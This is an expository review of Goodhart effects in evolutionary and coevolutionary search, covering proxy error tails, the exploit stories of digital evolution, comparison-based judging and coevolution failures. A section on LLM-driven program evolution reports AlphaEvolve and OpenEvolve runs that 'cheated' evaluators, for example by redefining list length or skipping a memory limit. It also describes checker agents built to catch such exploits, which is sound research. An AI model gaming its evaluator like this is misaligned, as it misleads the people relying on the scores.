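The 1% of exploits is a crude stand-in for how often the judge makes very large errors in a candidate's favour. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as the true goal plus an error. They keep only the candidates whose proxy value exceeds a threshold and work out what happens to the goal as the threshold rises. They call Goodhart's law weak if pushing the proxy further becomes useless for the goal, and strong if it becomes harmful. Which version applies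 depends on the tail of the error, that is, on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose a good candidate has V = 1 and a bad one has V = 0. The bad candidate needs an error larger by 1 to clear the same bar. The table shows how many times more likely the good candidate is to clear the bar for three kinds of error: a standard normal, an exponential with mean 1, and a power law in which the chance of an error above x is x^−2.5 for x ≥ 1.

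| Error | Bar at 2 | Bar at 3 | Bar at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7 | 17 | 110 |
| Exponential | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

With normal errors, a higher bar separates good candidates from bad ones more sharply, because errors large enough to carry a bad candidate over it are so rare that a high proxy value usually comes at least partly from V. With exponential errors, the good candidate's advantage is the same at every bar, so the selected candidates eventually stop getting better. This is the weak law. With power-law errors, an error of 5 is not much rarer than an error of 4, so almost every candidate that clears a high bar does so because of error, and V hardly matters. This gives the strong law. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, where the goal lies between 0 and 1, the average goal of the selected candidates rises as the bar rises, then falls sharply, and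 ends up where it would have been with no selection.

They also offer a rule of thumb for errors with thick tails. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half of the candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from cases in which the goal is bounded. If the goal also has a thick tail, selecting harder becomes counterproductive only at much stricter cutoffs, and if its tail is thicker than the error's, selecting harder is the right choice.

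These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Selecting too hard then loses the gains of moderate selection, but in the bounded example the result is no worse than a random pick. The exploits do far more damage because they combine large errors with very low true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so someone who checked only the average and spread of the errors would find nothing wrong. But the error's tail is thickest for the worst candidates, and the expected goal falls without limit as the selection threshold rises.

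Even normally distributed errors can do harm if their size varies between candidates, because selection then favors the candidates whose estimates are least reliable. Arbital gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest estimate belongs to a bad action about 90% of the time.

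El-Mhamdi and Hoang add a small simulation in which an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy value scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. They don't claim that this proves anything about real recommendation systems, but it does show that a proxy can correlate well with the goal across all candidates and still be highest for a candidate that scores far below the best.

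### Long searches and extreme results

In *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, Manheim argues that a long search is not in itself evidence of over-optimisation, because the problem may be hard or the search inefficient. Searching longer would always mean optimising more if optimisation consisted of sampling many points and keeping the best. Garrabrant had described this naive picture and doubted that it fits most forms of optimisation. Manheim points out that practical methods such as gradient descent, which moves step by step in whichever direction improves the result, concentrate on small regions and may never sample the rest.

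The calculations above use this naive picture, but they don't contradict Manheim. The number of candidates matters in them only because each draw is another chance to hit an exploit. Without exploits, the best of a million candidates would have an expected true value of about 3.4, and the long search would do no harm. Conversely, a search that starts next to an exploit may find it in the first few steps.

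Manheim suggests two other warning signs: an extreme proxy value and an extreme input. If the proxy value is extreme compared with most of the search space, especially on a tall, narrow peak, the search may have found something strange rather than something better. As an example of an extreme input, a search for cheap rockets might keep removing weight until it creates a structural weakness that shows only in situations nobody tested. He says causal failures can happen without extremes. For example, someone who wants to fill a cup with as much water as possible may move it next to a wall to catch more, and break it against the wall.

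The first of these signs is hidden in a search by comparisons, because a win rate can't go above 100%. A plane that wins every throw by a centimetre has the same win rate as one that a faulty measuring tape puts a kilometre ahead. Anyone checking for problems therefore has to look at the candidates themselves.

### What evolved in practice

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. In many of these stories, the search scored well on its measure but did badly at what the researchers wanted.

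| What the researchers wanted | What the search measured | What evolved | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures that walk | Average ground speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fall over | Score |
| Creatures that jump | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | Towers that stand still | Score |
| The same, after a correction | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | A heavy head on a pole, which somersaults | Score |
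| A repaired sorting program | Whether the output is in order | A program that always returns an empty list | Score |
| Carbon structures with low energy | Energy in a physics model | All the atoms at one point | Score |
| Gentle braking for landing aircraft | Simulated mechanical stress | Forces so large that the calculation overflows to zero | Score |
| Good play in the video game Q*bert | Points | A bug that yields points without end | Score |
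| Good play in five-in-a-row | Matches won | An opening move that crashes the opponent | Comparison |
| Organisms that copy themselves no faster than before | Speed of each mutant against its parent | Organisms that stop copying during the test | Comparison |

Several of these fit Manheim's account. The Q*bert bug raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million, which is an extreme proxy value. Another search in the collection found an extreme input, a lens system that was twice as good as the published ones but had one lens more than 20 metres thick. The braking problem shows how quickly a search can find an exploit. Robert Feldt, who ran that experiment in 1997, expected to wait many generations and became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately.

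A program-repair system called GenProg produced a failure closer to the causal kind. It scored each candidate program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, after which the scoring function gave every program a perfect score. In a tournament, every match is then a tie, so broken programs reproduce as often as sound ones.

*Reward hacking and Goodhart's law by evolutionary algorithms*, a 2018 post on the discussion site LessWrong, presents some of these stories as examples of Goodhart's law. In the comments, a co-author of the paper on the four variants objects that many of them involve ill-advised proxies, which were off target even in the typical case. Ground speed over ten seconds is arguably one of these. A tall block that topples is much easier to evolve than a pair of working legs, so the measure rewarded falling from the start.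 The braking simulation, however, seems to have been sound until the forces became too large for the computer's number format. Only a proxy that starts out sound should produce the rise and fall of the 1% calculation. If the proxy is off target from the start, selection may never help.

The stories can't show how common either pattern is. Lehman and colleagues picked them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and most describe what evolved at the end without tracking the true value along the way. The stories are still good evidence that exploits exist in many kinds of problems and that competent people fail to foresee them.

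### Scores and comparisons

Seven of the nine cases in the table used scores, but they are also relevant to comparisons because a tournament follows the order of the scores. If an exploit already has the highest score, replacing the scores with ranks or with wins and losses leaves it on top.

Selecting by rank limits how quickly an exploit can spread. Under proportionate selection, a Q*bert player with a million points would get about 40 times as many offspring as one with 24,000, while in tournaments of two a candidate can at most roughly double its share each generation. This leaves a few generations in which somebody might notice the exploit. But a tournament would give the same doubling to an exploit that was only one point ahead.

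The two comparison cases show that the fault can also arise when candidates have no individual scores. In the five-in-a-row contest, held in an AI class at the University of Texas in 1997, programs were compared by playing against each other. The board was infinite, and one student team's neural network could choose extremely distant squares. Its opponents expanded their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and forfeited. These wins were valid under the rules but had little to do with playing well. The trick worked only against programs that stored the board this way, so its success depended on which opponents were in the pool.

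The copying organisms come from an experiment by Charles Ofria on how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. To rule out other improvements, he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed flat for a while and then began to rise again. Organisms had evolved that stopped copying whenever the test's inputs appeared, which were always the same.

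Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that performed the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking the speed of each lineage in the normal environment and removing, in real time, any organism that outpaced its ancestors. He used the comparison to filter organisms rather than to choose the best, but a filter also selects for whatever gets past it.

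### When people are the judges

A person watching two of the simulated creatures would not mistake falling over for walking. This is one attraction of interactive evolution, in which people choose between candidates and the search varies the ones they like. It also suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. On the website Picbreeder, for example, users evolve pictures by picking the ones they want as parents. Lehman and colleagues report that Kenneth Stanley, one of its creators, was breeding variants of an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. A few choices later he had a car. Stanley was pleased with it, and since he had no fixed goal, it would be odd to call this a failure.

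In *A Framework for Search and Application Agnostic Interactive Optimization*, Powers, Pell and Bongard (2020) tried to make human choices usable by any search method, including methods that expect a score. Their program passes candidates from the search to a person and arranges them in a binary tree. When the search proposes a new candidate, the program asks the person whether it is better than the one at the top of the tree. If so, the candidate moves right; otherwise, it moves left. The program repeats the question with the next candidate on that side until the new one reaches an empty place, then gives it a score. A new best candidate gets one more than the score of the candidate directly above it, and a new worst gets one less. Any other candidate gets the average score of the two directly above it on its path.

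Taken literally, this rule can contradict the answers it is based on. Suppose the first candidate gets 0, a better one gets 1, and a third, which the person ranks between them, gets 0.5. The person then finds a fourth candidate better than the first but worse than the third. It goes below the third in the tree and gets the average of 0.5 and 1, which is 0.75. The search would then rank the fourth candidate above the third, even though the person made no mistake and judged it worse.

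The method still did well in tests with accurate answers. Powers and colleagues combined 13 search methods with 24 standard test functions and ran each combination 120 times, with 5,000 candidates per run, both with direct access to the function and with only the answers to comparisons. A simulated person answered each comparison by computing the function for both candidates and reporting which was higher. Nearly all combinations did significantly better with comparisons than with direct access, except that one method did worse on 12 of the 24 functions. Powers and colleagues suggest that the tree may smooth the problem, making the search less likely to get stuck on a mediocre solution.

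They then flipped some of the answers at random. With 95% accuracy, 34% of the combinations did significantly worse than with direct access, and only two did better. Even a 5% error rate can misplace many candidates. In a balanced tree of 5,000, placing a new candidate takes about 12 comparisons, and the chance that all 12 answers are right is only 54%, so nearly half of the candidates added late would end up in the wrong place. A tournament would probably be less affected by wrong answers because it makes new comparisons in every generation.

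These results provide little evidence about exploits. The simulated people judged candidates by the same function that the search was meant to maximise, and their errors were random, so no candidate could inherit a way of fooling them. Powers and colleagues were partly motivated by the hope that people would reject absurd solutions, such as a robot that gains height by getting hit by a car, but their experiment could not test this. They acknowledge that real people remain to be tested, and that people probably make fewer mistakes when two candidates are very different. Real people also have consistent preferences that are irrelevant to the goal, like S in the first calculation, and a search can breed for those.

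### When a language model writes the candidates

In the newest form of genetic search, the candidates are programs and a language model mutates them. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs and prompts a language model to modify some of the better-scoring ones. An evaluator, usually code that the user supplies, runs each new program and scores it. These searches still select by score, but a language model can write a whole exploit in a single step, whereas random mutation has to find one by chance. This would make exploits much more common than one in 10,000.

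Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the set-up. Some loopholes arose because evaluators checked a condition on a whole function only at separate points. A function required to be positive everywhere could then pass even if it dipped below zero between those points. Other loopholes arose because evaluators relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

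Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, observed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The paper describes such exploits as a frequent failure. One evolved program defined its own type of list and changed what a list's length meant. Before each experiment, another language model checked the set-up for known loopholes and caught many, but new ones commonly emerged during the runs. One user said that often, when the search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating." Bäuerle and colleagues don't count the affected experiments, so "frequent" rests on interviews and messages. But most of them work at Google DeepMind and have no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of their own system.

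*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) gives a more precise account. A language model stores intermediate results for text it has already read, and the researchers wanted a program that decides which results to throw away when memory is short. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type as AlphaEvolve. In the first round, two of four runs received a score of 95.6, exactly the same as a model that throws nothing away. The evolved programs had left out the step that cuts the list of results to keep down to the memory budget, and the evaluator never checked the list's length. Manheim recommends looking out for extreme values like this score.

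The researchers added the check, but a later, longer run ended in another exploit. The best program at step 1,264 was invalid, so they went back to the one from step 1,073. According to the proxy, the search had improved during those last steps. This resembles the rise and fall in the calculation with 1% exploits, although it is a single run.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how one program that exploits the scoring can make further search practically meaningless. Its inflated score gets it selected as a parent most often, and its descendants fill the population. In the paper's system, Vesper, a separate agent inspects each candidate's code and keeps suspected exploits from becoming parents. This stops them from spreading, though it doesn't improve the score itself.

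AlphaEvolve can use comparisons indirectly. Google Cloud's user guide *Quantify the optimization target* rules out any search in which a person has to judge each candidate. For goals that are a matter of taste, it recommends showing an expert pairs of outputs, recording which one the expert prefers, and fitting a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns the choices into a score. The search then maximises that score. The guide recommends this over having a language model grade the candidates directly, which it describes as slow, noisy and prone to exploits.

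The fitted score is transitive and consistent, so it removes cycles and random slips, but it keeps any preference for the wrong thing. If the expert prefers programs with a higher V + S, the model will learn to score programs by V + S, and it will also give confident scores to programs unlike any the expert saw. Reward models, which developers train on people's choices between a language model's answers, have the same problem. Another page of the guide, Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, warns that AlphaEvolve may raise one part of a combined score and neglect the others, or break a constraint because the rest of the score more than makes up for the penalty. Either can happen without a bug in the evaluator and leave the user with something they didn't want, because the weights describe the user's wishes only for the kinds of candidates they had in mind.

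## How can coevolving candidates keep winning without getting better?

In most cases so far, a search went wrong because its judge or evaluator was flawed. When the opponents evolve too, a search can go wrong even if every comparison is correct. Researchers accept this risk because evolving opponents can also make a search much better.

### Sorting networks and evolving tests

The best-known success of coevolution comes from Hillis (1990), *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*. Hillis was looking for short sorting networks. These are fixed lists of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. For 16 numbers, the shortest known network had shrunk from 65 steps in 1962 to 63 in 1964 and 60 in 1969. A network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort any numbers, so a complete test takes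 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sequences. Hillis scored his candidates on a small sample of these.

He placed 65,536 networks on a grid, let the better-scoring half reproduce with near neighbours, and ran the search for up to 5,000 generations. Each network had between 60 and 120 steps, and all started with the 32 opening steps that most of the best known networks share. The best result had 65 steps, no better than the 1962 design. The populations settled early on a few decent solutions and then stopped improving. After the first few generations, almost every surviving network also passed most of the tests, so the scores hardly separated better networks from worse ones.

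In other runs, the tests, which Hillis called parasites, evolved as well. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 sequences, and it scored a point for every sequence that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. When a flawed network became common, tests that exposed its flaw spread, and the network lost its advantage. These runs did not tend to get stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations, and they needed only a few tests per network. The best network had 61 steps, one more than the record.

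Hillis reports the best network of each kind and says the runs with parasites were consistently better, but he doesn't say how many runs he did. He also tried varying the tests over time or across the grid without evolving them, but left those results out because the evolving tests were the most interesting, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from evolving the tests rather than just varying them. Anyone can check a finished network for his problem on all 65,536 sequences, but most problems people use coevolution for have no such check.

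### A score that depends on earlier choices

A network that sorts 90% of all sequences will still sort 90% of them a thousand generations later, but its score can change as the test sequences evolve. It passes nine out of ten random sequences on average, but might pass none out of ten that evolved to make it fail.

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski contrasts typical selection, where earlier choices don't change how good a candidate is, with control, where early actions affect which later ones are good, as with a guided missile's moves. Hillis's search has features of both, because earlier survivors don't change a network's true value but do affect which tests it faces. Demski acknowledges a similar overlap in natural selection, which he classes as selection even though it looks more like an online algorithm, one that has to perform well as it goes along.

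This dependence made Hillis's tests useful, because they became harder as the networks improved. It also means a better score may reflect easier tests. Richter traces the typical failures of coevolution to uncertainty about whether progress in the measured score is also progress in true value.

### The Red Queen effect

Win rates can stay level whatever happens to true value. In the one-number game from the first section, the higher number wins. Suppose that two populations both average 30, and 200 generations later both average 80. Each wins about half of its games at the start and about half at the end. The win rates would look the same if both populations had fallen from 80 to 30. Within a single population, win rates must average exactly one half, because every win is another member's loss.

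Researchers call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay in the same place. They use the name loosely. Funes and Pujals's *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution* applies it to populations that beat the previous generation without improving in general, and other researchers apply it to populations that swing back and forth. A level win rate doesn't show whether the candidates are improving, because steady progress on both sides can also produce one.

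*Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) proves that selection through competition makes a population stronger against the mix of candidates it has just replaced. But if the comparisons are intransitive, the population may become weaker against a fixed reference group.

The circle of A, B and C from the second section shows both effects. A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, while their true values are 1, 2 and 3. In the run that started with 80% B, the population after one generation of tournaments wins 53% of its games against the original population. But its win rate against a fixed group of Cs drops from 78% to 76%, and its mean true value drops from 2.0 to 1.89.

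### The number games

In an ordinary game, it is hard to tell whether a failed search ran in circles or failed for another reason. So Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, invented games where anyone can read off a candidate's true value. Noble describes the set-up and results in *Co-evolutionary Design II*, a lecture at the University of Leeds. The games use two populations of 25 candidates, and in the basic version each candidate plays 15 members of the other population.

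| Candidate | Who wins a comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One number from 0 to 100 | The higher number | Both populations reach the maximum |
| The same, with one opponent instead of 15 | The higher number | The populations repeatedly lose contact with each other |
| Ten numbers | The higher on the number where the two differ most | Candidates specialise in a few numbers at a time |
| Ten numbers | The higher on the number where the two differ least | Poor progress, and true value sometimes falls |

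A candidate with ten numbers should be high on all of them. The games are so simple that a failure can't come from a hard problem or a badly written program. They make the causes of failure easy to see, but they can't show how often the same failures occur in real applications.

### Disengagement

The second row of the table is an example of disengagement. Suppose one population lies between 40 and 45 and the other between 60 and 65. Every member of the first population loses all its games and every member of the second wins all of them, so a 45 gets the same score as a 40, and a 65 the same as a 60. Selection has no differences to act on, and both populations drift at random until their ranges overlap again. In the meantime, the stronger population can lose some of its earlier improvement.

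The judge in this game is perfect and the comparison is transitive, so the failure comes entirely from the pool of candidates. A candidate that always wins or always loses gives no information about which of its opponents are better, just as a school test on which everyone gets full marks doesn't show which students are better.

Drawing a single opponent for each candidate makes selection much weaker, even before the populations separate. Suppose that one candidate would beat 80% of the other population and another would beat 60%. With one game each, they tie 56% of the time, and the better one comes out ahead only 32% of the time. With 15 games each, it comes out ahead about 85% of the time. Weaker selection presumably makes it easier for the two populations to drift apart.

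*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a doctoral thesis about these failures, attributes disengagement to one population outperforming the other so thoroughly that members of the same population get indistinguishable scores. Hillis's scoring of the parasites carries this risk because it rewards a test for being as hard as possible. If every network fails every test, a slightly better network scores no higher than the rest.

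### Overspecialisation

In the third game, the comparison uses only the number on which two candidates differ most. Suppose a generalist has 3 on all ten numbers, for a total of 30, and a specialist has 9 on the first number and 1 on the others, for a total of 18. They differ by 6 on the first number and by 2 on each of the rest, so only the first number counts and the specialist wins.

With only two numbers, this rule would always pick the better candidate, because the larger of the two differences also determines which total is higher. With three or more, several small disadvantages can together outweigh one big advantage, and the rule ignores them.

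The pool influences which numbers get ignored. If every candidate has about 2 on the seventh number, one that raises its own to 4 will rarely benefit, because the biggest difference is nearly always in another number. For the same reason, mutations can gradually lower the seventh number without reducing a candidate's wins. Once most candidates are high on the first number, it stops deciding games and another number decides them instead. This fits Noble's report that the candidates specialised in a few numbers at a time and that no true generalists evolved.

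Outside the number games, overspecialisation means getting very good at beating the current opponents while neglecting everything else the goal requires. A chess program that has faced only reckless attackers may defend very well but be unable to win a quiet endgame. Cartlidge warns that such solutions can be brittle, failing when conditions change slightly.

### Winning in circles

The fourth game reverses the rule, so two candidates are compared on the number where they differ least. This makes the comparison intransitive even when each candidate has only two numbers. One example is the set of candidates (1, 6), (4, 5) and (2, 4), where each candidate's true value is the sum of its numbers.

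- (1, 6) against (4, 5): the first numbers differ by 3 and the second by 1. The second numbers decide, and (1, 6) wins.
- (4, 5) against (2, 4): the differences are 2 and 1. The second numbers decide again, and (4, 5) wins.
- (2, 4) against (1, 6): the differences are 1 and 2. Now the first numbers decide, and (2, 4) wins.

The true values are the sums, which are 7 for (1, 6), 9 for (4, 5) and 6 for (2, 4). If most of the pool is (4, 5), selection favours (1, 6), and the average true value falls from 9 towards 7. Then (2, 4) takes over and the average falls towards 6, until (4, 5) takes over again. Each takeover results from genuine wins, but two of the three lower the average true value.

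Noble reports that true value in the full game with ten numbers sometimes fell, and he stresses that selection was pushing it down, not random drift. Watson and Pollack say such a population "chases its own tail", returning to the same strategies even though each step looks like an improvement.

However, an intransitive comparison does not always stop a search. Funes and Pujals study the version with two numbers using the simplest search they could think of, which keeps one candidate, makes a small random change and accepts the mutant if it beats its parent. They prove that this search makes steady progress in the intransitive game.

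The result is surprising because the judge is so bad. A mutant always wins if both its numbers are higher than its parent's and always loses if both are lower. When one number rises and the other falls, the smaller change decides, so the mutant wins only if its gain is smaller than its loss, which means its sum has fallen. If small changes are equally likely in all directions, the judge is right only half the time, and half of the accepted mutants are worse than their parents. The search still progresses because the other accepted mutants improve on both numbers, which raises the sum by more than the worse mutants lower it. On average, the search advances about 41% as fast as it would if the judge compared the sums.

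With ten numbers, selection drives progress more weakly because the comparison rewards a mutant only for its smallest change, and the smallest of ten changes is usually tiny. This may partly explain why populations fared worse in Watson and Pollack's experiments, though those experiments also used many opponents and set upper limits on the numbers. Funes and Pujals find that even with two numbers, limits keep the search from settling near the best corner of the allowed region, where hardly any mutations are improvements.

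They also describe games in which a search does much worse. Suppose candidates are points on a map. A mutant beats its parent if it lies to the north-east or south-east, but loses if it lies almost due east. Steps to the north-east and south-east are equally common, so over time their north and south movements cancel and the search moves east. Steps almost due west also win, because the parent then lies almost due east of the mutant, but they are too rare to matter if the losing zone is narrow. After enough steps, the current candidate is far east of the first and will almost certainly lose to it, although each new candidate beat the one before. Choosing the winner of a large tournament among mutants avoids this problem, because the winners cluster in one direction. It doesn't help in a perfectly balanced game, where the search wanders at random however large the tournament is.

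### Cycling and forgetting

*Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2018) distinguishes cycles in a game from cycles in the search. Rock-paper-scissors has a cycle in its rules, even if nobody ever changes strategy. A search cycles when each generation beats the one before it but the third is no better than the first. Cycles among players can also arise by chance. In Richter's example game, where some results are random, three of the five players beat one another in a cycle during the first round, although all five started with the same rating.

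Cycling usually involves forgetting. Suppose a population of chess programs has a good reply to a certain opening. The reply works so well that the opening disappears from the pool. The reply then wins no games, so selection no longer protects it from mutations. If 2% of the offspring lose it in each generation, only 36% of the programs still have it after 50 generations. The opening now works again and spreads, and the population has to relearn the reply. Anyone watching the win rates would see apparent progress at both ends of the cycle, even though the programs were only relearning what their ancestors knew.

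Forgetting can happen even when comparisons are transitive. A program that knows the reply may be better by every measure than one that doesn't, but comparisons within the current pool can't distinguish them.

These failures are still a practical concern. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) reports that in games where the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree, drifting opponents and noisy results often distort the signs of progress and can cause cycling and Red Queen dynamics.

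### Mediocre stable states

A population can also stop changing. Cartlidge describes a mediocre stable state as a poor equilibrium in which coevolution settles, and compares it to a local optimum in an ordinary search, a solution that no small change can improve.

Suppose all the chess programs in a population have learned to exchange pieces quickly and agree to a draw. Each scores half a point per game. A mutant that avoids the exchanges and plays for a win plays the resulting positions badly, so it wins 40% of its games and loses 60%. Selection removes it. A few more improvements might have raised its win rate to 70%, but they would have had to appear at the same time. The other programs keep drawing and get no practice at winning.

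Here the other candidates create the obstacle to improvement, unlike in an ordinary local optimum. The clumsy mutant might have scored well enough to survive and improve against opponents that also play for a win. A minimax equilibrium can also be a mediocre stable state, since by definition it only requires that no rival beats it on average.

Hillis's parasites broke up local optima because the tests changed whenever a flawed network became common. Coevolution doesn't break up local optima if both sides settle into behaviors that suit each other.

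### Partners instead of opponents

In cooperative coevolution, the populations supply parts of one design. A part gains nothing by making parts from the other populations fail, but its score still depends on how well it works with them. Richter calls such problems compositional, in contrast to test-based problems such as the sorting networks.

Suppose that one population consists of engines and the other of gearboxes, and each pair gets a score for the whole car.

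| | Gearbox 1 | Gearbox 2 | Gearbox 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing engine | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Standard engine | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The best car has the racing engine and gearbox 1. But if the search scores each engine by its average across all three gearboxes, the standard engine wins. Coevolution researchers call this relative overgeneralisation, where the search prefers parts that work well with many partners over parts that belong to the best team. Each car's score is correct, but it is a mistake to judge an engine by the average gearbox when the goal is one excellent car. The standard engine would be the right choice for someone who sells engines without knowing which gearbox the buyer has.

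The search may still recover, because the gearboxes evolve too. Suppose the two engines start out equally common, as do the three gearboxes, and the search uses tournaments of two. Gearbox 1 then averages 7.5 and each of the others 2.5. After one generation, the racing engine has fallen from 50% of the engines to 25%, but gearbox 1 has risen from 33% of the gearboxes to 56%. The racing engine now averages 5.6, so it beats the standard engine and spreads.

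A new part rarely starts as half the population, though. If the racing engine appears as a single mutant among 256 engines, it has almost no influence on which gearbox does best, and it loses every tournament against a standard engine. It reproduces only if a tournament draws it twice, so its chance of surviving the first generation is about 1 in 256.

Averages are not the only difficulty. In Richter's own cooperative model, each candidate works with the best member of the other population. In his simplest example, the partners are two numbers x and y between 0 and 8, and the team scores

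8 + 2 × (the smaller number) − (the larger number).

The best team (x, y) is (8, 8), which scores 16. If both populations have reached 4, the team scores 12. Raising x to 5 while y stays at 4 lowers the score to 11, and lowering x to 3 gives 10. The same holds for y, so neither population can improve the score by itself. Raising both numbers to 5 would give 13, but each population tests its mutants with the other's best member from the previous generation, which is still a 4. The pair therefore stays at 12, even though both populations are selected for the same team score and the comparisons contain no error.

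### Classifying strings of bits

Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, tested the benefits and costs of coevolution on the task of deciding whether a string of 149 bits contains more 1s or more 0s. This would be trivial for an ordinary program, but the candidates were rules for a cellular automaton, which is a ring of cells. The string supplies the cells' starting values. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its three neighbours on either side. After 320 steps, all cells should be 1 if the string had more 1s, and 0 if it had more 0s.

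Searches on this task typically find default rules first, then block-expanding rules and, in only some runs, particle rules. Default rules give the same answer to every string and are right about half the time. Block-expanding rules give one answer unless the string contains a long enough block of the other bit, which then grows until it fills the ring. They are right 55% to 72% of the time. Particle rules use moving patterns to combine information from different parts of the ring, and are right at least 72% of the time. The best rule known when Pagie and Mitchell wrote was right 86% of the time. They measured all these rates on random strings, which have nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

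Each search had 900 rules on a grid and ran for 5,000 generations. Every generation tested each rule on nine strings, the one at its own place on the grid and the eight around it. The evolutionary version used new random strings every generation, while the coevolutionary version evolved them. A string scored nothing if the rule at its place classified it correctly. Otherwise, it scored more the further its share of 1s was from one half, so a misclassified string scored more if it was easy. A modified version evolved only the number of 1s in each string and shuffled the bits at random every generation.

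| Search | Runs that found a particle rule, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Evolution with random strings | 2 |
| Coevolution | 86 |
| Coevolution of the number of 1s only | 23 |

All the searches used the same number of tests. Most earlier studies of this task found particle rules in 0% to 40% of runs, so 86% is high even if ordinary evolution's two successes were an unusually weak baseline.

Pagie and Mitchell identify one reason for the success. While block-expanding rules were common, strings evolved that consisted mostly of 0s but contained a misleading block of 1s, or the reverse. These strings fooled the block-expanding rules and gave more sophisticated rules an advantage. When the program shuffled the bits in every generation, such blocks couldn't evolve, and the number of successful runs fell from 86 to 23. That was still well above 2, probably because the mix of easy and hard strings continued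 to adjust to the rules.

However, the strings kept evolving against the particle rules too. Pagie and Mitchell took five good particle rules from the end of one run and tested them on strings from earlier periods. The rules did worse on strings from the particle period than on random strings with equally many 1s, so the evolved strings had picked up patterns that caused the rules to make errors. The rules that evolved against such strings also seem to have become less general. In the runs that found particle rules, the best rule was right 76% of the time on average after full coevolution and 80% after the modified version.

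This gap is suggestive evidence of overspecialisation, but the two averages come from different sets of runs. The modified search succeeded in only 23 runs, which may have been favourable ones where the rules had more time to improve. Full coevolution is still the better choice for a single run because it nearly always finds a decent rule, but the modified version looks better when there is time for many runs.

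Pagie and Mitchell report that coevolution on the same task generally oscillates. When most strings contain more 0s, rules that always answer 0 do very well. Strings with more 1s then defeat those rules and spread, and rules that always answer 1 take over until strings with more 0s return. At its peak, a rule that always gives the same answer can win almost every comparison, even though it is right on only half of random strings. Pagie and Mitchell started their runs with strings of all 0s, which provokes this oscillation, but on their grid it soon gave way to better rules.

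### Coevolution without a second population

Some of these effects can occur in algorithms not designed to be coevolutionary. Whitacre (2009), in *Evidence of coevolution in multi-objective evolutionary algorithms*, looks at searches with several goals, such as a search for a car design that is both fast and economical. One car dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. These searches often score a candidate by counting how many others in the population it dominates.

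This score depends on which other candidates are in the population. Suppose that car X has 9 for speed and 2 for economy, and car Y has 3 and 8. Neither dominates the other. If the population also contains a car with 8 and 1, X ranks higher because only X dominates that car. If it contains a car with 2 and 7 instead, Y ranks higher because only Y dominates it. Whitacre calls such reversals intransitive, but in the terms used here they come from the pool, since they involve no circle. They can't happen with a single goal, as in the one-number game, when all candidates face the same population.

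To find out whether this matters in practice, Whitacre removed every other kind of contact between candidates. He placed 64 candidates in four islands of 16. Each candidate produced only mutants of itself, and a mutant could replace only its own parent, which it did if it ranked higher within the island and the parent did not dominate it. Every 300 generations, Whitacre swapped candidates between the islands. He then made 100 mutants of each candidate and checked how often the change of neighbours changed the decision about replacing the parent.

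The neighbours changed no decisions on six problems with one goal, but they changed between 1.7% and 15.7% of decisions on six problems with two goals. On all six two-goal problems, the candidates had mostly settled down before the swaps and started moving again afterwards. The size of the swap had very little influence, and even exchanging a single pair could restart the movement. Whitacre shows this in detail for one of these problems and reports similar behaviour on the other five. He suspects that one candidate's move changes its neighbours' ranks, which sets off further moves.

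In these experiments, Whitacre imposed the changes of neighbours from outside. In an ordinary multi-objective search, selection and mutation change the population every generation without outside intervention, although the changes may be more gradual. He also points to earlier work in which rankings flipped in searches with only one goal, when each candidate was compared with just a few others.

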